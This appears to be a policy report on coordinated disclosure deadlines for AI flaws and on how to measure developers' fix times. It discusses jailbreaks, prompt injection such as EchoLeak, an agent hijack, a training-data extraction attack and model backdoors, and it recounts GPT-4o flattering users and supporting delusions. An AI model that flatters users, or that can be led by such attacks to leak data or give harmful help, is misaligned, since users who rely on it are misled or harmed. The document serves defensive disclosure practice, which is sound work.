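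| Who reports the vulnerability | Normal window | If the vendor releases a patch early | If attackers are already using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Same date | Probably sooner |
| Google Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Details 30 days after the patch | 7 days |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | Same date | A separate Google policy applies |
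| Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, March 2026 | 90 days | Full details 45 days after the patch | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days, by severity | Full details 30 days after the patch | 7 days |
| OpenAI | None | Usually when the vendor consents | May publish without consent |

Vendors whom Project Zero consulted warned that immediately cutting the disclosure deadline would expose unpatched vulnerabilities, and that they might have to fix the vulnerabilities Project Zero reported before more severe ones. Some might stop trying to meet the deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that exhausted maintainers will eventually give up.

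Anthropic's figures support this worry. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, and those that Anthropic sent without an outside check may include false alarms, so the remaining 88% is not a failure rate. Still, a shorter window before publication is unlikely to help a volunteer with a queue of such reports clear it faster.

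A deadline also puts less pressure on maintainers if the finder doesn't keep to it. In mid-2026, VulnCheck, a security company, counted ten findings that were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious vulnerabilities that were already overdue. The extension protects users of unpatched software, but maintainers also learn from it that the deadline can be extended.

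### Ninety days for ChatGPT in 2023

Researchers have already applied the software disclosure window to a flaw in a language model. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chat assistant and print passages memorised from its training data. Some passages contained real people's contact details. The team told OpenAI at the end of August, waited 90 days and published in late November.

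Two of the four claims fit this case well. Attackers could have used the prompt to collect personal data, so there was a reason to keep it private. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so it could block the prompt without waiting for customers to install anything. The claim about repair fits less well. The researchers distinguished between blocking one prompt and removing the underlying weakness, which was that the model had memorised the text. Ninety days was ample time to block the prompt but probably too short to remove the weakness, which might have required training a new model. Publication at least let other developers test their models for the same weakness.

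### When a developer can act in hours

The developer of a hosted model can often contain a flaw much faster than a software vendor can distribute a patch. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, bypassed the protections of an OpenAI product about half the time by combining ordinary software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks an AI agent. OpenAI says it fixed the problems within one business day. If the finder of such a flaw waited 90 days to publish, users would not be told about it until almost three months after the fix.

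Few outsiders can expect a developer to give their reports as much attention as a government laboratory's. A new safeguard can also block legitimate requests, as Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 did. So even if a developer can switch on a temporary block the same day, it needs time to test a repair on legitimate requests and on reworded versions of the reported prompt.

Project Zero's argument about patches also applies less to hosted models. Attackers can compare two versions of a downloaded program to see which lines the vendor changed, but they can't download a new filter that runs on a developer's servers. They can only notice that a prompt has stopped working, and only if they already knew the prompt. Users also don't have to install the repair, so the finder of a flaw confined to one hosted product can publish soon after someone has confirmed the repair.

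### When nobody can recall the copies

A person who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model can keep using the flawed version after the developer releases a fix. Even under a deadline, the developer can't repair copies it doesn't control, so publishing a working jailbreak for those copies will help attackers as much on day 90 as on day 1.

Companies that run the model in their products can replace it, add a filter or limit what it can reach, usually without knowing the exact prompt. For them, a short delay before publication is useful for preparing a warning and a mitigation. Keeping the whole flaw secret until everyone has updated would mean never publishing it.

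How much detail to withhold depends on who could be harmed. A backdoor in a downloaded model mainly endangers the people running it, who need enough information to recognise the file, so publishing full details could help more people than it harms. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon endangers everyone else, and the person running the model may be the attacker, so publishing a working prompt would mostly help attackers.

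### When many developers have the flaw

When a jailbreak transfers across several developers' models, each additional developer who receives the report makes a common deadline harder to meet and a leak more likely. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of finishing a repair within 60 days. The chance that all ten finish in time is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). If each also has an independent 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%.

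When a flaw affects several developers' models, a coordinator can set one publication date for all of them, because waiting for the slowest developer would let one company keep the flaw secret indefinitely. On that date, the coordinator can publish a general account of the flaw and withhold the prompts that still work on unrepaired models. The account can name the developers that haven't finished their repairs, which keeps some of the pressure that full publication would create.

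Anthropic's policy for the vulnerabilities that Claude finds has a similar provision. When the same vulnerable pattern affects many software projects, Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support they need to respond before publication. This is easier with open-source projects, where anyone can search for the faulty code, than with AI models, because companies often don't disclose which models their products use.

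### When users would want to know at once

Keeping a behavioural flaw secret has little value when attackers can't use it. At the earlier estimate of 36 excessive doses a month from Larch, a 90-day wait would allow about 108, while an immediate warning would let parents check a leaflet or call a pharmacist.

There is still a case for giving the developer a few days' notice. It may find a mistake in the test, repair the filter before the story appears, or need to tell other companies that use the model about the flaw. But if the flaw is habitual flattery and the developer expects to study it for a year, a deadline won't produce a repair. Telling users promptly lets them discount the assistant's praise or choose a different product, and competition for those users may put more pressure on the developer than a private deadline would.

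Project Zero's early announcements don't adapt well to flaws of this kind. They name the vendor and product but give no details, which is useful to a phone maker that can ask its supplier for more. A notice that mentioned only a report of an unspecified problem with Larch wouldn't help a parent. Adding the words "children's doses in Welsh" would make the notice useful but would also disclose almost all of the flaw.

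### Transluce's two classes

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, divides flaws partly along these lines. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, covers flaws that its staff discover during evaluations. It treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
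- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the affected developer first about ordinary breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and about a small number of severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that let users get help with hacking or biological weapons. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. If other systems may have the same flaw, Transluce may also tell their developers and the platforms that host them.

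Most problems with model behaviour fall into the other class, behavioural flaws. Transluce's examples include flattery, manipulation, harm to users' mental health, hate speech and a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Its staff decide case by case whether to give advance notice. They consider whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep consumers from choosing a safer product. By these criteria, Larch's developer would probably get a short period of notice because it could repair the filter quickly, while a developer whose model flatters everyone might get none.

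Transluce allows five kinds of exception:

- **Dangerous information.** It may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially when nobody can feasibly patch the flaw, as with open-weight models.
- **Future tests.** It may keep some attack prompts private, so that it can check whether a repair works on prompts the developer hasn't seen.
- **Uncooperative developers.** It may give no notice to a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
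- **Binding agreements.** A non-disclosure agreement signed in return for special access may override parts of the policy.
- **Privacy.** It may remove sensitive personal information.

The exception for uncooperative developers gives companies a reason to offer safe harbour, because a company that threatens testers may first learn of its flaws when they are published. But under the exception for binding agreements, a developer could offer Transluce deeper access on condition that it publishes less, and readers might never learn what was left out.

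Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability is also hard to apply to some jailbreaks. It includes universal jailbreaks but requires a feasible, specific fix. If a fix only has to block the reported technique, a developer can usually provide one. If it has to remove the tendency behind the technique, Vassilev's argument suggests that no complete fix exists, and the jailbreak would move to the class with no set window. The policy would be clearer if severe jailbreaks kept the 60-day limit either way.

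Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. As Transluce describes it, under requirement 5.4 evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they discover during their evaluations. Transluce doesn't mention a required number of days, so another evaluator could apparently choose a different window. A published policy still lets the developer know the terms before the evaluation starts and lets outsiders check whether the evaluator followed them.

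### Policies that set no date

Developers' rules for people who report flaws are often less definite. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but gives no date for publication. It asks people who find a vulnerability not to reveal even that it exists until they receive written notice from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

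OpenAI also aims to reply within three business days and asks finders to keep the details private while it works on a fix. Once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, it will agree on a publication timeline with them. The finder has no date to rely on if the fix never arrives, whereas OpenAI's earlier bounty rules had a 90-day aim.

From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore expect other people to repair serious software vulnerabilities within 30 days, while its policy for outside reports sets no limit on its own repairs. The two situations differ somewhat, because a finder who reports to Anthropic may be a stranger with a mistaken claim, whereas Anthropic normally has a person review its findings before sending them. That difference justifies counting the time from when the company confirms the vulnerability, or from the end of a short period for checking, but it doesn't justify having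 no deadline. A finder can always publish without permission, but she may lose the safe harbour by doing so, which makes the threat of publication less believable.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy sets publication terms specifically for jailbreaks. Both exclude problems with model behaviour, and Anthropic's directs jailbreak reports to a separate address. Someone who finds a jailbreak outside a bounty may therefore have no agreed publication date and no clear statement of what she may publish. Longpre and Appel recommend that developers publish a disclosure policy as part of a dedicated programme for reporting flaws. A default publication date would be a sensible part of that policy.

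The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, to send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and to submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines apply to reports to authorities and, like the 72-hour rule in the CVE pilot, don't set when a finder should publish.

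### Publishing without giving away the method

A finder can publish the existence of a flaw, the affected models, the success rate, the dates and the state of the repair while withholding the prompts that make the attack work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain their methods but withhold details that could enable misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers for deciding how widely to share findings about biological risks. The Forum warns that even a general report can draw attention to a way of misusing AI, so on the most dangerous subjects, the description of a flaw needs as much care as the prompts.

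Withholding evidence also prevents other researchers from checking a claim, and a developer could hide an embarrassing flaw by labeling it dangerous. Letting an independent laboratory examine the withheld material would reduce both problems.

Publishing a hash can help prove that a finding existed without revealing it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it. Anthropic publishes a hash for each vulnerability it has reported or plans to report, and readers can compare it with the full details later. The hash proves only that the finding existed when the hash became public, because the earlier "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records. Anyone who does this for a jailbreak should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, because an attacker could otherwise guess a short prompt and check each guess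 against the hash.

No organisation has adopted the windows below as a standard. These windows adapt the software and Transluce periods to what a developer can repair and what users can do in the meantime. Each runs from the day the finder sends a report that lets the developer reproduce the flaw, and a confirmed repair allows earlier publication. If attackers are already using a flaw, 7 days is a better limit for a general warning.

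| Type of flaw | Window | What to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software vulnerability in a hosted AI product | 30 days | Full technical details and dates | Customers' data |
| Prompt injection that leaks data from one hosted product | 30 days | The route, the data at risk, the success rate and any remaining weakness | Text that still works on other products |
| Broad jailbreak of one hosted model | 30 days, or 60 if the developer shows progress | The model, the severity, the success rate and the state of the repair | Working prompts until the developer blocks them, and some test prompts afterwards |
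| Backdoor or other exploitable flaw in an open-weight model | 30 days to prepare a warning | The affected files, how to recognise them and how to limit the harm | Attack details that users don't need to protect themselves |
| Transferable jailbreak | 60 days, with one date for all known developers | A general description and each developer's progress | Prompts that still work on any major model |
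| Behavioural flaw that could injure users | From no notice to 7 days | The product, the risk, what users should do and the test results | Private conversations and some questions for later tests |
| Behavioural flaw with no quick repair, such as flattery | No fixed wait; a few days for the developer to check the facts | The method, the results and how often the behaviour occurs | Private conversations and some questions for later tests |
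| Jailbreak that gives serious help with biological weapons | 60 days for a general notice, if the notice itself is safe | That the flaw existed, the dates and whether the repair passed an independent test | Prompts, answers and method, with no automatic release date |

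## Measuring how long flaws take to fix

When a flaw becomes public, outsiders can ask how long its developer took to fix it, but the developer can often give several accurate answers, depending on which events it counts as the start and end. An average over many flaws also depends on how the developer treats those it hasn't fixed yet.

### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose the pharmacist first notices Larch's dosing flaw on 2 March, tests it and reports it on 8 March. The developer confirms the flaw on 22 March and temporarily blocks every Welsh question that mentions medicine on 24 March. It releases the retrained filter on 21 April and finishes testing it on new questions on 3 May.

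| Clock starts at | First mitigation (24 March) | Full fix (21 April) | Verified fix (3 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (2 March) | 22 days | 50 days | 62 days |
| Report (8 March) | 16 days | 44 days | 56 days |
| Confirmation (22 March) | 2 days | 30 days | 42 days |

The developer could truthfully say that it acted within 2 days, even though the pharmacist waited 62 days for the repair. The discovery date is a poor start for comparing developers, because only the finder knows it and the developer isn't responsible for how long she takes to report the flaw. Starting at confirmation leaves out the time spent checking reports, which rewards a developer for confirming them slowly. The report date is better because both sides have a record of it. The most useful end date is the date the fix is verified. The date of the first mitigation should be shown separately, because that is when most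 parents stopped getting wrong doses.

The choice of start and end points can also change which company looks faster at fixing flaws. Schoen (2022), writing for Google's Project Zero, split the repair times of three web browsers into the days until a patch appeared in the public source code and the days from then until users could install it.

| Browser | Bugs | Report to public patch | Patch to release | Report to release |
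|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 days | 24.6 days | 29.9 days |
| WebKit (the engine of Apple's Safari) | 27 | 11.6 days | 61.1 days | 72.7 days |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 days | 21.1 days | 37.8 days |

WebKit's engineers wrote patches faster than Firefox's, but Firefox's users got fixes in about half the time. Firefox keeps security patches out of its public code until shortly before release, which makes it look slower at writing patches and faster at releasing them. Only eight of the bugs were in Firefox, so its averages are the least reliable.

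Researchers who lack the report date sometimes measure fix time from the publication date instead, which can produce negative values. In *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, the median fix came 19 days before the vulnerability was published. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) defined time-to-fix as the time from disclosure to a patched release, but found patches dated before disclosure and focused instead on how long vulnerabilities had existed.

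*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 vulnerabilities that had left traces in a project's records at least a year before publication. The median time to patch them was 9 days, but the median time to disclose them was 619 days. The researchers chose these cases for their delays, so the 619 days isn't typical of software in general, but the cases show that a flaw disclosed late may have been fixed quickly. Even after roughly three hours of work on each vulnerability, the researchers could find the report, patch and disclosure dates for only about half of the 94.

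### Including the flaws that are still open

Suppose a developer has received reports of ten flaws. It closed seven of them after 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 45 and 90 days. The other three are still open after 60, 120 and 200 days.

The simplest statistics use only the closed flaws. Their mean fix time is 210 ÷ 7 = 30 days, and their median is 20 days. Both figures leave out the flaw that has been open for 200 days, more than twice as long as any closed flaw took to fix. Treating the open flaws as fixed today would also be wrong, because their actual fix times will be longer.

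Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know that each of these patients survived for at least a certain time, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate uses that information. For flaws, it estimates S(t), the share still open t days after the report:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

The product has one factor for each day, up to day t, on which the developer closed a flaw. In each factor, n is the number of flaws known to be open just before that day's closures, and d is the number closed that day. A flaw that is still open counts towards n only up to its present age, so the flaw that has been open for 60 days counts on day 45 but not on day 90.

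| Day | n | d | 1 − d/n | Share still open, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.800 |
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.700 |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.600 |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| 45 | 5 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.267 |

The median is day 30, the first day on which S is 0.5 or lower. Some statistical software instead reports the midpoint of the period during which S is exactly 0.5, here day 37.5, so a developer should state which rule it used.

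The ordinary mean can't be calculated, because nobody knows when the remaining flaws will close. A mean restricted to 200 days is possible, and gives the average time a flaw stays open during its first 200 days. It is the area under the curve, found by multiplying each value of S by the number of days it lasts:

5×1 + 3×0.9 + 4×0.8 + 8×0.7 + 10×0.6 + 15×0.5 + 45×0.4 + 110×0.267 ≈ 77 days

The mean has risen from 30 days to 77, though the developer's work hasn't changed. More than half of the 77 days comes from the period after day 45, and the flaws that were quick to fix don't affect that part.

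Suppose someone retests the flaw closed on day 20 and finds that the repair failed. The flaw reopens and is still open on day 200. The mean time to fix among closed flaws rises only from 30 days to 190 ÷ 6 ≈ 31.7. On the Kaplan-Meier estimate, the share still open is 0.6 on day 30 and doesn't reach 0.5 until day 45, so the median rises from 30 days to 45. The restricted mean rises from 77 days to about 96.

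This correction works only if someone checks for returning flaws and updates the record. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), a study of Java packages, treats a vulnerability as patched at the first release without it, and acknowledges that it doesn't account for vulnerabilities that reappear later. If a repair works for some months before it fails, the developer should also record how long it protected users.

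The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes flaws that drop out would have closed at about the same rate as flaws of the same age that remain. This is reasonable if a flaw is open only because someone reported it recently. The estimate also can't make up for a small sample. For the original ten flaws, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median starts at 12 days and has no upper limit. Two developers with ten flaws each could have very different medians by chance.

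### What software fix times look like

The most recent large set of figures comes from Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) and covers the companies that install patches. According to the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), these companies took a median of 43 days to fully fix a vulnerability in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are using, up from 32 days a year earlier. They fully fixed only 26% of these vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38%.

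The increase doesn't necessarily mean that security teams became less diligent, because the median organisation had 50% more of these vulnerabilities to patch. The figures cover 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The summary doesn't explain how the 43-day median relates to the 26%. If both describe the same vulnerabilities, the median probably covers only the minority that organisations finished fixing, so it would have the same weakness as the 20-day median in the example.

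The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. Abbasi (2026) explains in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) used survival curves to follow vulnerabilities over time, whereas most statistics only count closures at the end of the year. In 2025, 35% of the affected installations were still unpatched 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability, up from 27% in 2024, so the median on that curve must be under 28 days. Abbasi also gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure.

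The medians of 9 days, under 28 days and 43 days may all be correct. The 9 days are counted from when a scanner detects the vulnerability, while the curve starts when CISA lists it. The 43 days may be longer because an organisation has to patch every affected computer to fully resolve a vulnerability. Neither Verizon nor Abbasi states that the 9 and the 43 come from the same sample. Qualys sells software for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits from the conclusion that manual patching can't keep up, but its records also show that the percentage left unpatched can fall while the backlog grows. Over four years, the number of installations still unpatched at day 28 rose from 31 million to 184 million, while their share of all installations with these vulnerabilities fell from about 45% to 35%.

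*The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) found that developers took a median of 34 days to fix a CVE in a very large collection of open-source code. Project Zero's older figures cover mainly large vendors. According to Schoen, bugs the team reported took an average of 67 days to fix in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Over the three years, Microsoft averaged 83 days, Apple 69, Google 44 and the Linux developers 25.

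These averages include only fixed bugs, but that matters little here, because vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 bugs. Project Zero also reported bugs to a different mix of vendors each year, but the changing mix of the named vendors doesn't explain the improvement. Weighting each vendor's 2021 average by its share of the 2019 reports still gives an overall average of about 53 days. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the vendors that received fewer reports each, which Schoen groups together. Their combined average fell from 63 days to 29. Schoen warns that this drop may reflect the team's choice of targets. He adds that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports unusually quickly because the team will publish any bug they don't fix by its deadline.

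An average that covers only fixed bugs is much less informative when most bugs are still open. In May 2026, Anthropic said that serious vulnerabilities found by its Mythos Preview model took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities reported to them, according to Techzine. Many of the other 455 had been reported recently, so they might still have been patched quickly.

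Two of Anthropic's later totals make that less likely for its reports as a whole. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities of all severities. Its dashboard shows that by 2 November it knew of 629 patches for everything it had reported. Even if all 629 were for the first 1,596 vulnerabilities, at least 60% of that group still had no known patch, so the group's median time to a known patch exceeds 164 days. Some of these reports may be mistaken or duplicates, and Anthropic may not know of every patch, so the true median could be lower, but it is unlikely to be close to two weeks.

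The dashboard also stops measuring before the fix is released. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a vulnerability as "patched upstream" once a patch has landed after the report. In Schoen's browser data, about four-fifths of the time between report and release came after the patch landed.

### How a fix time can mislead

Developers usually fix easy flaws first, so a new reporting programme will have a short average fix time in its first months, when only easy flaws have closed, and a longer one later, even if its engineers work at the same speed throughout. Clearing a backlog can also make a developer look slower. If the developer in the example fixes the flaw that has been open for 200 days, the mean fix time of its closed flaws rises from 30 days to 51. The Kaplan-Meier median and the mean restricted to 200 days don't change.

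A change in the severity of flaws can make a developer look faster or slower at fixing them, as the comparison of Larch's and Alder's developers showed. Research on software gives no simple correction. A study of Android found that more severe vulnerabilities survived longer, but *The Secret Life of CVEs* contradicts this. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) concludes that severity makes no difference in the Linux kernel. A developer should therefore publish separate figures for each severity level.

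Duplicate reports distort the Kaplan-Meier estimate as well as the simple average. Suppose nine more people report the flaw that the developer closed in 5 days, and the developer counts each report as a separate flaw closed in 5 days. The mean time to fix closed flaws falls from 30 days to 16. The Kaplan-Meier median falls from 30 days to 5, because 10 of the 19 apparent flaws closed on day 5.

A developer should merge duplicate reports of a flaw and measure the time to fix it from the earliest one. At the CVE Program's July forum, Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom described organisations that discover a vulnerability internally and receive the same finding from outsiders months later. Measuring from the outside report would leave out those months, so the date of internal discovery should count as the first report.

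The measured fix time can also be very short if a narrow block counts as a repair. Larch's developer could have blocked the pharmacist's 50 questions in an afternoon, but that would not have protected parents who worded their questions differently.

Some flaws also leave the statistics when a developer retires the model. If the three open flaws in the example belonged to a retired model and the developer deleted them, its mean would go back to 30 days. Counting retirement as a repair would give a mean of 59 days, even though those three flaws were never repaired. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is unreliable here too, because a developer may stop working on difficult flaws once it plans to retire a model.

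Users are no longer exposed to a hosted model once it is retired, so the developer should record retirement as a separate outcome, along with how long each flaw had been open. The developer should then run the same tests on the replacement. If a flaw is still there, its time to fix should still be counted from the original report. Copies of an open-weight model remain in use after it is retired, so its flaws remain open.

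### What counts as closed

A developer that publishes a fix time should also publish its rule for counting a flaw as fixed, including which tests it runs, what success rate it allows and how it checks for side effects. It should write the rule before starting the repair, because otherwise it could choose a test that the repair happens to pass.

The developer should retest the flaw with new prompts of the same kind as those in the report, using the same product and settings as the finder. It should keep these prompts private until it finishes testing, so that engineers can't tune the fix to them.

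The allowed success rate means little without the number of attempts. Larch's developer required a rate below 10% and closed the report after Larch gave a dose in answer to 3 of 50 new questions. If the true rate were exactly 10%, Larch would still give a dose in 3 or fewer of 50 answers about 25% of the time. To keep the chance of passing at that rate below 5%, the developer could allow at most 1 dose in 50 questions or 4 in 100. The developer should set a much lower limit and use a larger test for a flaw that an attacker can try to exploit thousands of times.

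The rule also needs to cover side effects. The temporary block on Welsh questions about medicine would pass any test that counted only doses, but it would also stop a parent from asking how to store an antibiotic. To detect this, the developer could ask 100 harmless health questions in Welsh before and after the repair, and keep the report open if Larch refused many more of them afterwards. When Anthropic repaired Fable 5, it didn't say how many more harmless requests its new classifier flagged.

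### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented repair of a behavioural flaw took place in April 2025. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Many users complained, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had supported delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

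OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the probable causes of the sycophancy. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably favoured flattery and weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited it. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought they might have caused the problem together.

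OpenAI's tests before the release missed the flaw. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. The company released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

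OpenAI monitored feedback for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. It published a first statement late on 29 April and the longer explanation on 2 May.

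The first mitigation took about three days from the start of the release, and the full rollback took about five. Measured from when OpenAI recognised the problem, the mitigation took less than a day and the rollback about two days. The usual measure, which starts at the first complaint, can't be calculated because OpenAI gives no date for that complaint. OpenAI also hadn't announced the update in advance, since it expected the changes to be subtle, so users had no clear date from which to compare the model's answers.

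The rollback was quick because OpenAI hosted the model and still had the previous version. It ended users' exposure to the update, but the time it took is a poor estimate of how long OpenAI would need to train a model that doesn't flatter people. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but published no rate of flattery before or after, so outsiders can't tell how much flattery remained. The tests OpenAI had used to approve the update couldn't have verified the repair, because they didn't measure flattery.

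OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when other results look good. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. If it does announce these changes, outsiders will at least be able to tell which version they are testing.

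### Other AI cases with dates

Public accounts of other AI repairs often lack one of the dates needed to calculate a fix time.

| Case | Known dates | Fix time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Release began 24 April 2025; system prompt changed 27 April; rollback finished about 29 April | About 3 days to mitigation and 5 to rollback, counted from release |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Reported January 2025; fixed in May | Three to five months from report to fix |
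| Fable 5 bypass | Export controls on 12 June 2026; new classifier announced 30 June | Unknown, because Anthropic gives no date for Amazon's report |
| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data | Reported late August 2023; published late November | Unknown; 90 days is the time to publication |
| OpenAI agent hijack found by CAISI | No exact dates | One business day, by OpenAI's account |

These cases can't show which company fixes flaws fastest. OpenAI could restore an old model, while Microsoft had to close an attack route through several protections. The times are also measured from different events, and cases that receive this much publicity are unlikely to be typical. Anthropic's dashboard covers many more repairs, but they are to other people's software, not to Claude.

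### A minimum public table

Schoen asked software vendors in 2022 to publish combined figures for their fix times. A table with one row for each flaw would be more useful, because readers could choose which dates to measure between and include unresolved flaws. Project Zero already publishes something similar for the bugs it reports. For each resolved 2025 report, it lists the vendor, the product, the report and fix dates, the number of days between them and the first known date on which a user's device was protected. Unresolved reports stay in a separate table until the vendor fixes the bug, declines to fix it or calls the behaviour intended.

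An AI developer would need a few more fields. Larch's entry could look like this if the developer ran the larger test.

| Field | Larch's entry | What it allows readers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | L-017: gives children's doses in Welsh; one report | Follow the flaw and see whether duplicates were merged |
| Type and severity at confirmation | Behavioural; could injure users | Compare similar flaws |
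| Affected version and product | Larch 3.2, free website | Check the same system and its successors |
| Reported | 8 March | Start the clock |
| Confirmed | 22 March | Separate checking from repair |
| First mitigation | 24 March: temporary block on Welsh medicine questions | See when the danger first fell |
| Full fix | 21 April: retrained filter | See how long engineering took |
| Verified | 3 May, by the developer | Stop the clock and see who checked |
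| Retest | Dose in 4 of 100 new questions; 4 allowed | Judge whether the repair worked |
| Side effects | Refused 3 of 100 harmless questions, compared with 2 before | See what the repair cost other users |
| Status | Closed; retest due on Larch 4 | Find open, reopened, declined and retired cases |

The developer should add each row when it confirms the flaw, because a table of completed repairs would leave out the slowest cases. It should also publish how many reports are still waiting for confirmation and how long the oldest has waited. Otherwise it could keep a difficult flaw out of the table by never confirming it.

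Above the table, the developer should give the date of the latest update and the number of flaws with each status. It should then give the Kaplan-Meier median for each type and severity, along with a restricted mean that uses the same time limit every year, such as 200 days. If fewer than half of the flaws in a group are estimated to have closed, it should state that the median hasn't been reached rather than report the median of the closed flaws.

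A public list of open flaws could help attackers, so the developer can list a jailbreak with only its broad category, dates, severity and status. The developer can report flaws on the most dangerous subjects only in yearly totals. An independent laboratory could hold the full records and retest a random sample of closed flaws, including some that the developer closed unusually quickly.
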